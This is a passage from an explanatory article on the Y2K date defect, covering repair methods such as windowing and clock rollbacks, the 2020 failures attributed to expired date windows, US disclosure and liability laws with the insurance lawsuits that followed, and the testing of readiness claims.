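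Poorer countries had fewer people to repair their systems. In January 1999 the World Bank published a survey of 139 developing countries, which the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem summarised a month later. Only 54 had started national programmes, and only 21 were repairing systems. The bank listed a lack of computing professionals, money and awareness among the obstacles.

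Many organisations brought in contractors to list, repair and test their systems. The Senate Special Committee worried that this created a security risk, because nearly every company and public agency had opened its systems to outsiders to some degree.

According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, estimates in 1996 put the cost of repairing business software on mainframes at $1 to $2 a line. Forecasters expected the cost to pass $4 by 1998 as skilled programmers became scarce. Instead, it fell to a few cents a line because automated tools became fast and accurate at fixing code. Repairing a 300,000-line accounting program would cost $9,000 at 3 cents a line, compared with more than $1.2 million at the forecast price.

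Y2K repairs suited automation because they were repetitive. A large program might compare dates in thousands of places, and each comparison needed much the same change. Once a tool could find the comparisons reliably, it could make most of the changes without a programmer.

The total cost probably fell less than these prices imply. The Senate committee mentions a common estimate of $1 a line, which covered assessing and testing the code as well as repairing it. The centre attributes its figure of a few cents to tools for fixing code. That figure may exclude testing, which the GAO had expected to take more than half the budget.

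The savings also came late. The centre says that powerful code-checking tools unavailable in 1998 greatly sped up repairs and testing in 1999. But federal planners wanted repairs finished by mid-1998, so an agency that kept to the schedule did most of its work before the best tools were available. Late starters gained more from the tools, but they risked the tools not arriving in time.

Organisations also reduced how much code they had to repair. Some scrapped old systems, and the US Postal Service completely renovated its information infrastructure. Others postponed work on systems that were not mission-critical. When a supplier repaired a commercial product, all its customers could install the new version. Carleton University in Canada updated thousands of machines this way, though staff often had to travel across campus to do it.

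### Expansion, windowing and setting back the clock

The Senate committee's 1999 report lists ten ways to deal with the defect, from buying new software to doing the work by hand. The main methods for keeping an old program running differed greatly in how much work they took and how long they lasted.

| Method | Work needed before 2000 | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Date expansion | Change programs and stored data together; slow and expensive | After the year 9999 |
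| Fixed window, pivot year 50 | Change programs only; quicker and cheaper | 1 January 2050 |
| Fixed window, pivot year 20 | The same | 1 January 2020 |
| Sliding window | Change programs only, with a slightly longer rule | No set date, but old records can change meaning |
| Clock set back 28 years | Change one setting; quickest and cheapest | 1 January 2028 |

Date expansion was slow because it changed the layout of the data. Suppose a customer record has a name in the first 30 characters, a six-digit date of birth in the next six, and an account balance after that. Expanding the date to eight digits moves the balance two places to the right. A program written for the old layout will read the last two digits of the date as the start of the balance. The owner therefore has to convert the file and every program that uses it at the same time.

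Carleton used this method for the mainframe that held its research, grades and accounts. Danny Allan, who worked on it, told IT Brew that he and his colleagues started eighteen months ahead.

A program can store the full year without making the record longer if it uses a binary number instead of two decimal digits. Two characters occupy two bytes, or 16 bits, which can represent 65,536 different numbers, enough for any year the program is likely to need. But any program that still expects two digits will misread the field, so the owner again has to change the data and every program that reads it together.

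Windowing leaves the stored data unchanged, so the owner can repair one program at a time. In *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (Dorobek, 1999), government and industry officials called it a "Band-Aid" and said it was mostly for organisations without the time or ability to revamp their code. Its defenders argued that a well-chosen window could last 60 years, long enough to redesign the software.

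O'Gara (2020) quotes an estimate from New Scientist that 80 per cent of computers fixed in 1999 used windowing. That was the last and most hurried year, so the share for the whole effort may have been lower. In the same passage, the academic Dylan Mulvin calls windowing "the worst of all possible solutions" because it only delayed the problem. This seems too harsh for a program that its owner planned to scrap in 2005, though fairer for one with no retirement date.

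The crudest repair was to set the computer's clock back, ideally by 28 years. Dates then fall on the same weekdays and leap years match, because 28 years contain exactly 1,461 weeks unless they include a century year without a leap day, such as 1900. For example, a computer in 2000 could be set to 1972, which also began on a Saturday and had a 29 February.

If a computer's clock is set back from 2000 to 1972, a loan with a stored start date in 1998 appears to start 26 years in the future. A more careful version of this fix, called year shifting, subtracts 28 from every year that enters a calculation and adds 28 to every year that comes out. The loan then starts in 1970 and is correctly treated as two years old in 1972. But a program that keeps all its shifted dates between 1900 and 1999 can only handle real dates from 1928 to 2027, so it also has a date window.

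The Senate committee's final report of February 2000 said that most repairs outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks. Elsewhere it says only that "many" countries and organisations had used them. The committee gave no count, and it admitted that little was known about how far other countries had automated their infrastructure. Rollbacks were probably common, but the claim that they were the majority is not well supported.

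### How a window fails

A program with a fixed window and a pivot year of 20 reads values from 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and values from 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. On 31 December 2019 it reads the current year, 19, as 2019. The next day it reads 20 as 1920. If it then calculates the time since an inspection in 2019, it gets 1920 − 2019 = −99 years, the same kind of error that the window was meant to prevent in 2000.

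Programmers had a good reason to choose a pivot year of 20, even though it would fail in 2020. A fixed window of two-digit years can cover only 100 years, so a later end means a later start. With a pivot of 50, a bank's computer would read a birth year of 35 as 2035, and in 1999 most banks had many customers born before 1950. A pivot of 20 covered customers aged up to 79 at the time.

Programmers could reduce this conflict by using a different pivot for each kind of date. Few businesses needed to record an invoice from 1935, so invoices could have a much later pivot than birthdays. Using several pivots meant programmers had more rules to write, test and remember.

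A sliding window moves with the current year. Suppose the window covers the 80 years before the current year and the 19 years after it. In 1999 it runs from 1919 to 2018, and in 2020 it runs from 1940 to 2039, so in 2020 the program correctly reads 20 as 2020. But the meaning of a stored date can change without anyone editing the record. The program reads a birth year of 35 as 1935 in 1999 and as 2035 in 2020.

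For birthdays, a programmer can end the window at the current year, because nobody has a birth date in the future. The program then misreads the birth years only of people aged 100 or more, so it would still have invited the 104-year-old in Winona to an infant class.

Two programs with different windows can each work correctly on their own and still misread each other's data. Suppose a lender uses a pivot of 50 and an insurer uses a pivot of 20. The lender sends the insurer a record of a mortgage that ends in 2035, with the year stored as 35. The insurer's program reads it as 1935 and treats the mortgage as finished. The two programs interpret the values from 20 to 49 differently and the other 70 the same way. In 1999 they could have exchanged records of current transactions without an error, so a test that used only those records would have missed the problem.

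The same thing can happen between two machines from one manufacturer. IBM i, an operating system for business computers, reads two-digit years as 1940 to 2039. In 2022 IBM added an option to use 1970 to 2069 instead. A lender making 20-year loans in 2022 would need it, since the older window turns 2042 into 1942. But a machine with the new setting reads the years 40 to 69 as a century later than a machine with the old setting does.

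### What failed in January 2020

A few temporary repairs failed long before 2020. The computer scientist Peter Neumann had a mail system with two-digit years, and its Y2K fix failed on 1 January 2001. Ducklin's *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* explains how this could happen. A rule that reads only 00 as a year in the 2000s gives the owner one extra year, and the owner can keep moving the cutover later instead of repairing the program. If the cutover is at the end of 2019, the program fails at the start of 2020.

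Several systems failed in 2020, and the press was quick to blame old Y2K repairs. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) repeated this explanation from New Scientist, which described windowing as a rule that assigned 00 to 20 to the 2000s. Taken literally, that rule would have handled 2020 correctly and failed in 2021, though the general idea is right. It is less clear whether windowing explains the well-known failures.

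The fault with the best public explanation was in Splunk, software that companies use to collect and search the records their computers produce. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* explains that the software found dates by comparing incoming text with patterns stored in one file. The pattern for a two-digit year accepted only values beginning with 9, 0 or 1, which covered 1990 to 2019. From 1 January 2020, the software did not recognise 20 as a valid year and could put in the current year instead or misread the date.

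The fault affected every unpatched version of the main product, on any operating system, if the customer let the software detect dates automatically and the data had two-digit years. Wrong dates could distort search results and change how long the software kept data. Customers could not correct the dates afterwards, so they had to install the patch and load the data again.

According to the New Scientist article, Splunk's customers included 92 of the 100 largest American companies on the Fortune list, so a single file could have caused trouble in most of them. Kohler, a network specialist at RWTH Aachen University, forwarded the warning to colleagues on 27 November 2019, five weeks before the deadline (Kohler 2019). Splunk patched its own cloud service automatically and gave customers who ran the software themselves four ways to fix it.

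The Splunk bug was a real two-digit-year fault with a window that ended in 2019, but it was not a leftover Y2K repair. Splunk was a new company in 2003, and its programmers wrote a date rule with a short life after the industry had spent years removing such rules.

The replacement will also expire. Splunk told customers who edited the file by hand to add the digit 2 to the pattern, which makes it accept years 00 to 29 and reject 30 from 1 January 2030. The same file had a pattern for Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970, and that pattern was due to fail in September 2020. The printed correction raised its upper limit to 1,699,999,999 seconds. The count passed that limit on 14 November 2023, so the correction worked for less than four years for anyone who made the edit and never upgraded.

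About 14,000 parking meters in New York stopped accepting credit cards and prepaid parking cards, though drivers could still pay with coins or a phone app. The same fault affected dozens of American cities, including Washington, Austin and Las Vegas, according to the New York City Department of Transportation's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020). Workers had to reconfigure each meter, and by 3 January 2020 crews working around the clock had finished just over 1,750. NY1 (2020) reported that they finished the rest by 7 January, two days earlier than the city had expected.

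New York City and its parking meter supplier gave different causes for the failure, and neither mentioned two-digit years. City officials said the payment software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020 that the supplier had never updated, according to CBS New York's *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards*. The supplier, Flowbird (formerly Parkeon), blamed a configuration error in an anti-fraud setting that had disabled card payments. Both accounts could be true if the anti-fraud setting had the end date.

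Ducklin doubted that the meters had a Y2K-type bug, because the city said that card payments stopped on 2 January, and a century error should have appeared on New Year's Day. This is weak evidence, since Flowbird said they stopped on 1 January. Perhaps the city reported the later date because few people tried to pay on the holiday. The better reason for doubt is that an expired setting is enough to explain the failure. The meters are still a good example of correlated failure, because many cities had bought the same software with the same date in it.

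In Poland, cash registers made by Novitus failed to change their date to 2020. Gut and Niemiec reported for Radio Kraków that tills were closed in shops, pharmacies and cinemas. Novitus, one of the country's three largest makers of cash registers, could not repair the machines remotely. A pharmacist in Kraków said a technician had to collect every register, take it to a service centre and bring it back. She also knew of companies with 200 registers, none of them working. Novitus called the fault a clock error and said it was the first of its kind in 25 years. An expired date window could cause this fault, but so could many other clock errors.

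The wrestling game *WWE 2K20* also stopped working at midnight on 1 January 2020. Its developers issued a fix within 24 hours, and until then players could get it running by setting their clocks back to 2019. The game had come out only a few months before, so it could hardly have contained an emergency repair from 1999. By contrast, an early version of Microsoft's calendar program Schedule+ definitely had a date window, from 1920 to 2019, and would not accept later dates. Microsoft said this was by design.

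Splunk and Schedule+ are therefore the clearest cases of windows that ended in 2019, and neither was a hurried Y2K repair. The other failures had different or unconfirmed causes. These cases do not show that Y2K repairs lasted well, because newspapers were much more likely to notice a broken parking meter than a payroll program that misread 2020, which a company could correct without telling anyone.

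### Why there was no register of temporary repairs

Twenty years before the failures, the Senate committee warned in its final report that software repaired by windowing might have problems as the pivot year approached. It also warned about systems that exchanged two-digit years but used different pivots. Organisations would have to replace temporary patches with permanent repairs, deal with the less important systems they had put off, and eventually undo their clock rollbacks.

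But the committee predicted few long-term effects, and it thought the most likely problems would come from software nobody had repaired at all. It also believed that publicity about Y2K had made future technical staff much less likely to be surprised by date problems, though Splunk is a good counterexample.

The committee left the permanent repairs to the owners, and the bodies that might have checked on them were about to shut down. The committee's mandate ended on the day of the report, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. The committee thought a similar body could be useful for future computer problems, but a new body would not automatically have inherited a list of old repairs.

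Private owners also had little reason to contribute to such a list. The committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report their failures in public. They had even less reason to report a repair that still worked. Admitting to a temporary repair might worry customers, while the benefit would come years later and might go to a different manager.

A private register would have been easy by comparison. The owner of each program needed to record the pivot year, the date on which the window would first cause trouble, and the person responsible. Many organisations had just properly documented their old systems for the first time and could have added this information there. The federal government could have gone further by adding a column for each repair's expiry date to the regular progress reports its agencies were already sending to the OMB, which would have taken almost no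 extra work in 1999.

The main reason people did not do this was probably that they expected to replace the software first. Programmers had made the same assumption when they left out the century in the 1960s. It was often correct, and the owner of a program that was retired in 2005 lost nothing by using a window. But nobody could tell in advance which programs would survive, and after 2000 no one had a deadline for finding out.

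Some of the remaining repairs will fail on predictable dates. A clock set back 28 years in 2000 will hit the original defect again on 1 January 2028. The older IBM i window ends after 2039, and a program with a pivot year of 50, the Senate committee's example, will read 2050 as 1950. Programs that process future dates will have problems sooner, as some did before 2000.

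## US laws on disclosure and liability

A company that had tested a common controller or payroll program could have saved other users work by publishing the results, but few did. Companies' lawyers feared lawsuits, and many companies also worried about losing an advantage over competitors, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. So firms repeated one another's tests while the deadline approached.

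Some forecasters expected Y2K litigation to cost more than $1 trillion, about ten times what the United States eventually spent on repairs. The federal government first pressed companies to disclose more, then reduced the legal risk of disclosure, and finally limited what companies would owe if their systems failed.

### What companies had to tell investors

The SEC already required public companies to report known risks likely to have a material effect on their business, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. In October 1997 its staff reminded companies that this rule applied to Y2K, and in January 1998 they gave more specific guidance. According to the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998), 10 per cent of annual reports filed in early 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000", compared with 70 per cent after the January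 guidance.

SEC staff read the filings of 1,023 companies and found that many lacked the detail about Y2K that investors would expect. Some companies left Y2K out because they had decided it was not a material threat. Others seemed to be hiding bad news. According to the Senate Special Committee, off-the-record conversations suggested to Senate staff that many corporations would rather pay an SEC fine than see their share price fall.

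In November 1997 Senator Bennett introduced a bill to make the SEC require more disclosure about Y2K. The SEC issued stricter guidance in July 1998, after Bennett and his colleagues called the agency to a hearing. A company now had to discuss Y2K if it had not finished assessing its systems, or if the problem would have a material effect "without taking into account the company's efforts to avoid those consequences". A company could no longer omit the problem just because it expected its repairs to work. Companies that met either condition had to describe their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans.

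The SEC expected the vast majority of companies to have something to disclose. Its chairman wrote to executives at more than 9,000 of them, as the agency announced in *Chairman Arthur Levitt Sends Letters to More Than 9,000 Companies* (1998). In November, the SEC published *Year 2000 Disclosure Frequently Asked Questions* (1998).

A 1995 law gave companies some protection from liability if their forecasts were wrong. It created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements to investors, which shielded companies that met its conditions. The SEC said this could cover an estimate of repair costs, though the law's text did not extend the safe harbor to state courts. Companies wrote these filings for investors rather than for engineers at other companies, who needed to know which controller had failed and how to fix it.

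### The disclosure law of October 1998

In July 1998, the Clinton administration sent Congress a draft law to protect businesses that shared Y2K information in good faith, as Burton recounts in *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*. Bennett and Senator Christopher Dodd, the vice-chairman of the Senate committee, introduced it in the Senate. The U.S. Congress passed it as the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), and Clinton signed it on 19 October.

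The Act protected almost any communication about readiness, including plans, test results and repair methods. Anyone who sued over a false statement had to prove that it was material and that the speaker had known it was false, meant to deceive, or been reckless about its accuracy. This required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. Companies were therefore fairly safe if they made honest or even careless mistakes.

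The Act protected trade associations that passed on other people's results, if they made clear that they had not verified the information or named someone else as its source. It also gave some protection to companies that published bad test results for another firm's product. To win a defamation case, that firm had to prove that the publisher knew the results were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

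A company got further protection if it put a statement about its own systems or products in writing and labelled it a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". For example, if a manufacturer warned in a labelled letter that one of its controllers would stop working in 2000, a customer who sued over the controller could not use the letter to prove the defect. A judge could limit this protection if the company had acted fraudulently or in bad faith. Companies could also add the label to statements they had made since January 1996, if they notified the recipients or posted a notice online within 45 days.

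The Act also let competitors cooperate on repairs and exchange information without breaking antitrust law. This exemption lasted until July 2001 and did not cover agreements to boycott anyone, divide a market, or fix prices or output.

Federal agencies could survey companies under a special procedure. Unless a company consented, the agency could not share the answers with anyone else, even under the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit. A regulator could still obtain the same facts through its ordinary legal powers and act on them, so a company could not use the survey to hide a violation.

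The Act did not protect sales offers or advertisements to consumers. In lawsuits under the securities laws, it also did not protect SEC filings. The Act protected what firms said when selling Y2K repair services only if they warned buyers that it might reduce the buyers' legal rights.

The Act neither required disclosure nor protected companies from claims over the defects themselves. The manufacturer in the example could safely write its letter, but it might still have to pay for the damage its controller caused.

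### The Y2K Act of July 1999

The Senate committee thought lawsuits over Y2K failures could spread from one company to the next. If a supplier failed to deliver parts, its customer might break its own contracts and be sued in turn. Congress responded with a second law, the *Y2K Act* (1999), Public Law 106-37. The committee's final report misprints the number as 106-31.

Before suing for damages, a customer had to send the supplier a written notice describing the defect, the harm and the remedy it wanted. The supplier had 30 days to reply, and another 60 days to carry out any repair or mediation it offered. If the supplier did not reply, or did not say what it would do, the customer could sue at once. A customer that sent notice after early October 1999 might have to wait until after the rollover to sue for damages, but it could still ask a court to order the supplier to act.

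The Y2K Act also generally required each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault, with exceptions if another defendant could not pay. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, a plaintiff can collect the full damages from any one defendant.

Suppose a software company is 20 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss and a bankrupt consultant is responsible for the rest. Under joint and several liability, the software company could owe the full $1 million. Under the Act, it would owe $200,000 plus part of the consultant's unpaid $800,000. On the most natural reading of the text, that part is 20 per cent, or $160,000, for a total of $360,000. If the software company had been reckless, it would owe another $80,000.

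The Act gave more protection to plaintiffs with little money. If a person had a net worth under $200,000 and had lost more than a tenth of it, the solvent defendants had to cover the whole unpaid share. The same rule applied to a consumer who sued individually over a consumer product. A defendant that had knowingly committed fraud or had intended to cause harm was liable for the entire loss. These rules for dividing liability did not apply to contract claims.

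Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, required clear and convincing proof. The Act capped them at $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was less, but only for individuals worth up to $500,000 and organisations with fewer than 50 full-time employees. The cap did not apply if the defendant had intended to injure the plaintiff.

For many businesses, the limits on economic losses probably mattered more than the cap. A company generally could not recover lost profits through a negligence claim unless a contract allowed it or the failure had damaged other physical property. Courts also had to enforce most written limits on liability strictly, so a customer that had signed a contract excluding lost profits was unlikely to recover them.

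Customers also had a duty to mitigate their losses, so they could not recover damages they could reasonably have avoided by using information they had or should have had. A supplier that published a free repair could therefore reduce what it owed to customers who ignored it. This gave suppliers a reason to publish repairs, whereas the 1998 Act had only made it safer to do so. The rule did not apply to losses a customer suffered by reasonably relying on a supplier's deliberate lie.

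Under the Y2K Act, a class action over a defective product could go ahead only if the defect was material for most class members. The Act moved many class actions into federal court, but not those with fewer than 100 members or those seeking less than $10 million and no punitive damages.

The Y2K Act excluded claims for personal injury and wrongful death, so a patient hurt by a faulty dialysis machine had the same right to sue as before. It also excluded most securities lawsuits. It applied to lawsuits brought after 1 January 1999 over failures that occurred before 1 January 2003.

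### Whether limited liability discouraged repairs

Trial lawyers and consumer groups commonly object to laws like the Y2K Act because the threat of a lawsuit gives a supplier a reason to fix its product. Suppose a repair costs $1 million, and without it there is a 50 per cent chance that customers will lose $3 million. A supplier that is liable for the whole loss expects to pay $1.5 million if it does nothing, so the repair is worth making. If the law halves its liability, it expects to pay $750,000, so leaving the defect alone is cheaper. Its customers then bear the other half of the expected loss.

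Congress replied that liability could also discourage repairs. In the Act's findings, it stated that fear of lawsuits was leading many people with technical expertise to avoid Y2K projects. This is plausible, because a consultant who repaired one program in a long chain might have to pay for a failure that was mostly someone else's fault. Proportionate liability reduced that risk. But the findings include no figures for how many people turned down work.

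Owners of faulty systems had strong reasons to repair them even without lawsuits, because failures would lose them business. The objection is more convincing for suppliers. A company that had sold a product years earlier might lose little if the product failed, apart from its reputation and whatever a court made it pay.

The Act did limited harm because it became law less than six months before the rollover, when most large organisations had already decided what to repair. Small businesses had made fewer of these decisions. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee cited a survey in which more than 40 per cent of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing. The Act capped punitive damages for many of these firms, which reduced the pressure to make repairs on some of the companies that most needed it.

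Congress could have made more of the protection depend on effort. A bill in the Alaska Legislature proposed to shield businesses that had used reasonable care to prevent or remedy the damage. Congress set a similar condition for waiving some government fines. Agencies had to waive the fine for a small business's first violation only if the business had made a good-faith effort to fix its systems beforehand. But a supplier that had made no effort still benefited from proportionate liability. A reasonable-care test would have kept more of the incentive to repair, though courts would have had to decide what counted as reasonable.

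### The lawsuits against insurers

Some of the largest Y2K lawsuits were over the cost of successful repairs. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Y2K sue and labour claims* counts nine major American cases in which businesses tried to recover these costs from their insurers. The telephone company GTE sued in June 1999 for as much as $400 million, and Xerox sued for $183 million a few weeks later, according to FindLaw's *Insurance Coverage For Y2K Costs*.

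The companies relied on the "sue and labor" clause in their property insurance. Under such a clause, the insurer helps pay for reasonable steps to prevent a loss the policy would cover. The companies argued that they had prevented enormous losses and that their insurers should share the cost of doing so.

In *Port of Seattle v. Lexington Insurance* (Agid 2002), a Washington state appeals court ruled against the Port. The court rejected the Port's claim that the two-digit year was a computer virus, because it could not copy itself into other programs. The court also held that the defect was an "inherent vice", a flaw within the property that damages it, which the policy excluded. The Port had argued that the cause was external, because nothing would have gone wrong without the change of date. In the opinion, Agid compared this argument to blaming freezing weather for the collapse of porous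 bricks that were unfit for outdoor use.

The Port was also claiming under policies that ended by 1 January 1999, a year before the losses it was trying to prevent would have happened. Because the insurers would not have had to cover those losses, they did not have to pay for preventing them.

A policyholders' lawyer said in *Court denies coverage in Y2K sue and labor suit* (Business Insurance, 2002) that the decision could influence other cases if courts followed its reasoning on inherent vice and the sue-and-labor clause. The federal district court in GTE's case followed that reasoning the next year. Another lawyer, David Schlecker, thought GTE had also lost partly because of gaps in its evidence, according to *Insurers Dodge 381 M Y2K Bullet* (National Underwriter, 2003).

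GTE had spent about $350 million on repairs, close to its 1996 estimate of $361 million. It appealed, arguing that two-digit years could not be a defective design because they had been standard in the industry and had complied with government rules. The appeals court disagreed. In *GTE Corporation v. Allendale Mutual Insurance Company*, Chertoff (2004) wrote for the court that a design could follow industry practice and still have a shortcoming that the owner had to pay to correct. Otherwise, a company could charge its insurer for almost any software upgrade.

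Chertoff gave an example of what the policy would cover. If a date fault disabled a building's fire protection and the building burned down, the insurer would pay for the building but not for correcting the software. In both cases, the organisation that owned the faulty software had to pay to repair it.

### Whether companies disclosed more

Companies published more about Y2K as the deadline approached. By the rollover, nearly every business with a website linked to a statement about its readiness, according to the Senate Special Committee's final report. The committee credited the 1998 Act with easing antitrust concerns and the Y2K Act with encouraging suppliers to cooperate, but it had helped pass both laws and so was not impartial.

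The evidence that the 1998 Act caused the increase is weak. The share of annual reports mentioning Y2K had already risen to 70 per cent before Congress passed it. Four months afterwards, the committee still found disclosure poor in most industries, and companies continued to blame lawsuits and competition. Disclosure improved later in 1999, but by then customers were demanding answers and companies had more finished repairs to report. A count of published statements also cannot show whether they were accurate or whether engineers had exchanged the test results that would have saved the most work.

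The Y2K Act is even harder to judge. Few systems failed seriously, so courts had little chance to see whether its limits would leave customers with large losses they could not recover. Some disputes may have ended out of court during the notice period, as Congress wanted, but private settlements leave little public evidence. No one can count the repairs that suppliers skipped because they expected to owe less, since many of those defects may never have caused a noticeable failure.

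Both laws expired before 2020, when the date windows used in some Y2K repairs ran out. The 1998 Act protected only statements made by 14 July 2001, and the Y2K Act covered only failures before 2003. Neither law would have protected a supplier that warned its customers in 2019 about an old repair with a pivot year of 20.

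## Checking claims of readiness

A company could publish a statement that it was ready without explaining how it had checked its systems. Its customers had to decide whether to believe the statement before they could see what happened in January 2000. They could ask for test results, take the company's word, or look for an outsider who had inspected the work.

Checking a claim of readiness also required a definition of "compliant". In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published four rules, which Thomas says contracts and audit standards increasingly cited. The first was that no date could interrupt a system's operation. The second required date functions to behave consistently before, during and after 2000. The third required every stored or exchanged date to have a century, either written out or inferred by an unambiguous rule, so windowing was allowed. The fourth required software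 to recognise 2000 as a leap year.

### The five steps of the GAO testing guide

According to the GAO, agencies reported in May 1998 that only about 40 per cent of their mission-critical systems were ready. The GAO circulated a draft of its testing guide in June and published the final version in November, two months before the OMB's deadline for finishing validation.

Rona Stillman, the GAO's chief scientist for computers, compared the work to "sweeping the freeway with a toothbrush" in Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998). In the same article, Nancy Peters, who ran Y2K sales at the contractor CACI, said that agencies had no time to do everything by the book and needed "innovative shortcuts". She had a commercial interest in saying so, but the timetable supported her claim.

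The GAO used the guide to review the US Customs Service, which had over 20 million lines of COBOL to repair. The five steps worked like this:

1. Test infrastructure. The agency appoints a test manager, defines compliance and sets up somewhere to test. Customs reserved part of its mainframe to run on future dates and engaged an independent reviewer.
2. Unit testing. Programmers test each piece of software alone, such as a routine that counts the days between two dates.
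3. Integration testing. They combine the pieces and check that they work together. At Customs, users and testers had to sign off the software before it could go further.
4. Acceptance testing. Users help test the complete system on the hardware it will run on. Customs also tested security, speed and performance under heavy load, because a repair could damage something other than dates.
5. End-to-end testing. The agency tests the whole chain of systems that carries out a task, including systems that belong to other organisations.

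The independent reviewer at Customs used an automated tool to search code that programmers had already repaired and tested. By January 1999 the reviewer had covered 84 per cent of the mainframe code and found 0.7 errors per 10,000 lines. If the mainframe held 20 million lines, that is about 1,200 errors in the code searched. Many may have been harmless, because the tool also reported departures from the agency's windowing standard. But the earlier tests had missed them all, which is a good reason to run a second check by a different method.

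End-to-end testing was the hardest step to organise because no single owner controlled every system. Banks ran joint market tests for this reason, and utilities held drills. In May 1998 Customs exchanged test data with four software companies, whose products served 32 per cent of the importers that sent it data. The test went well but provided no direct evidence about the other 68 per cent.

The Defense Department had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. It identified almost 500 critical military tasks, and for each one commanders listed the smallest set of systems it needed, called a "thin line". One missile-warning task needed 65 systems, according to GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999). Thin lines made the testing manageable, but a fault in a system outside the line could go unnoticed. In June 1999, 245 of the department's 2,038 mission-critical systems were still not ready, including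 some needed for the tests. In October GAO was still asking for plans to test 31 mission-critical systems end to end.

### A clock-forward test, step by step

Suppose a company wants to test its billing system in March 1999 by setting the clock forward.

1. Back up the system and disconnect the test machine from the network. Microsoft's *Windows Operating System Interactions with BIOS and Real Time Clock* also told testers to close all applications and turn off time synchronisation. Otherwise the network could correct the false date in the middle of the test, or the machine could send false dates to other computers.
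2. Age the data by moving all its dates forward by the same amount. Without this step, a bill issued on 1 March and due 30 days later would look months overdue in December. Adding 301 days moves the issue date to 27 December and the due date to 26 January 2000, so the bill now spans the rollover. Both dates also keep their day of the week, because 301 days is exactly 43 weeks.
3. Set the clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and let it run. Then check the date and do some ordinary work, such as sorting bills and charging interest.
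4. Repeat the rollover with the machine switched off.
5. Run the clock from 28 February 2000 to 29 February and on to 1 March. Route Fifty's *Do not pass Go, do not collect 2000 without the dating game* (1999) adds 31 December 2000, because some programs would not expect a 366th day.
6. Restore the machine from the backup before anyone uses it again.

The fourth step was necessary because many PCs had two clocks. The operating system kept the time while the PC was on, and a battery-powered chip kept it while the PC was off. The chip updated only the last two digits of the year, and the century was stored separately. A PC could therefore have the right date after midnight while running but get the wrong year from the chip when it next started. According to Thomas, PCs with one version of Award's start-up software went back to 1994 if they found a date after 1999, and no other software could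 override this.

Tests that set clocks forward found faults that owners did not expect. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut an assembly plant in Sterling Heights and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system blocked everyone from entering or leaving, and the time clocks stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At the Millennium Dome in London, testers started the clock at 23:55 and got so many errors at midnight that the messages scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

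These cases come from Thomas's lecture, and people tend to retell the dramatic ones. He also quotes a more systematic test by the food company Kraft, which checked 832 industrial controllers. About 10 per cent used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or roughly three controllers, had a problem. Kraft treated all 832 as mission-critical because it would have to destroy any food it could not be sure was properly cooked. Kraft learned from the tests which few controllers to fix, so it did not have to replace the rest as a precaution.

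The tests could also do damage. IBM warned that changing the clock in either direction could make user IDs, passwords, data files and licences expire, or set off automatic functions. The Irish Times' *Applications once again* warned that some licensed programs might not work even after the tester had restored the correct date.

Testing put files marked "keep permanently" at particular risk. According to InformIT, IBM marked these files with the code 99/365, which can also be read as the 365th day of 1999, or 31 December. If a tester moved the clock past that day, the storage software could treat the files as expired and delete them.

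Setting the clock back after a test did not undo everything. MC Press Online's *Don't Touch That System Date!* told owners of the AS/400, an IBM business computer, that nobody could predict what would happen when the machine encountered a file with a future creation date. Testers therefore needed a spare machine or a full backup.

Testers could also leave the computer's clock alone and give the program a false date. CFO's *Testing the Code* describes a tool called TicToc that did this. It cost $10,000 to $30,000, and the computing subsidiary of Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi used it. This method avoided many of the hazards of changing the clock, but it did not test the clock itself.

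A successful clock-forward test showed only that the tested functions worked with the test data on the chosen dates. Digital, another computer maker, told customers that testing could not replace inspecting the code. For example, a weekend test could easily miss a faulty routine that ran only once a year.

The test also revealed little about connected systems because the tester had disconnected the machine first. Two programs with different pivot years, for example, could both pass and still misread each other's dates.

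### Letters from suppliers

Most organisations could not test everything they had bought, so they asked the manufacturers for assurances. Auditors increased the demand. By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had told their clients to have all business-critical systems certified. Without certification, the auditors might not be able to approve the accounts on the assumption that the company would stay in business.

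A supplier's letter cost the customer almost nothing, but it usually contained little evidence. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, quotes a warning from QLogic, a component maker, that its products would not be compliant unless the rest of the customer's computer was too. The warning was reasonable, since a disk controller cannot correct a wrong date from the computer's clock, but it left the customer to find out whether the whole system worked.

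Suppliers also had a financial interest in declaring old products non-compliant, because they could then sell customers new ones. According to Thomas, some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. Customers therefore could not assume that a refusal meant the equipment was faulty.

In a two-day test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, the Air Force found date problems in systems that were supposed to be compliant, including commercial software. The test convinced the Air Force that it could not simply rely on suppliers' letters assuring compliance. The published account does not include how many systems failed or how seriously, so it cannot be used to estimate how often those letters were wrong.

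Letters were most useful when they contained facts that a customer could check, such as the version tested, the dates used and the faults found. The 1998 disclosure law made it safer for suppliers to give such details. But many senior officers wanted a guarantee that nothing would fail, which no engineer could honestly give. One Air Force manager had to spend a week recertifying a system after a minor change, although he had told his superior that the change had virtually no chance of causing a Y2K failure.

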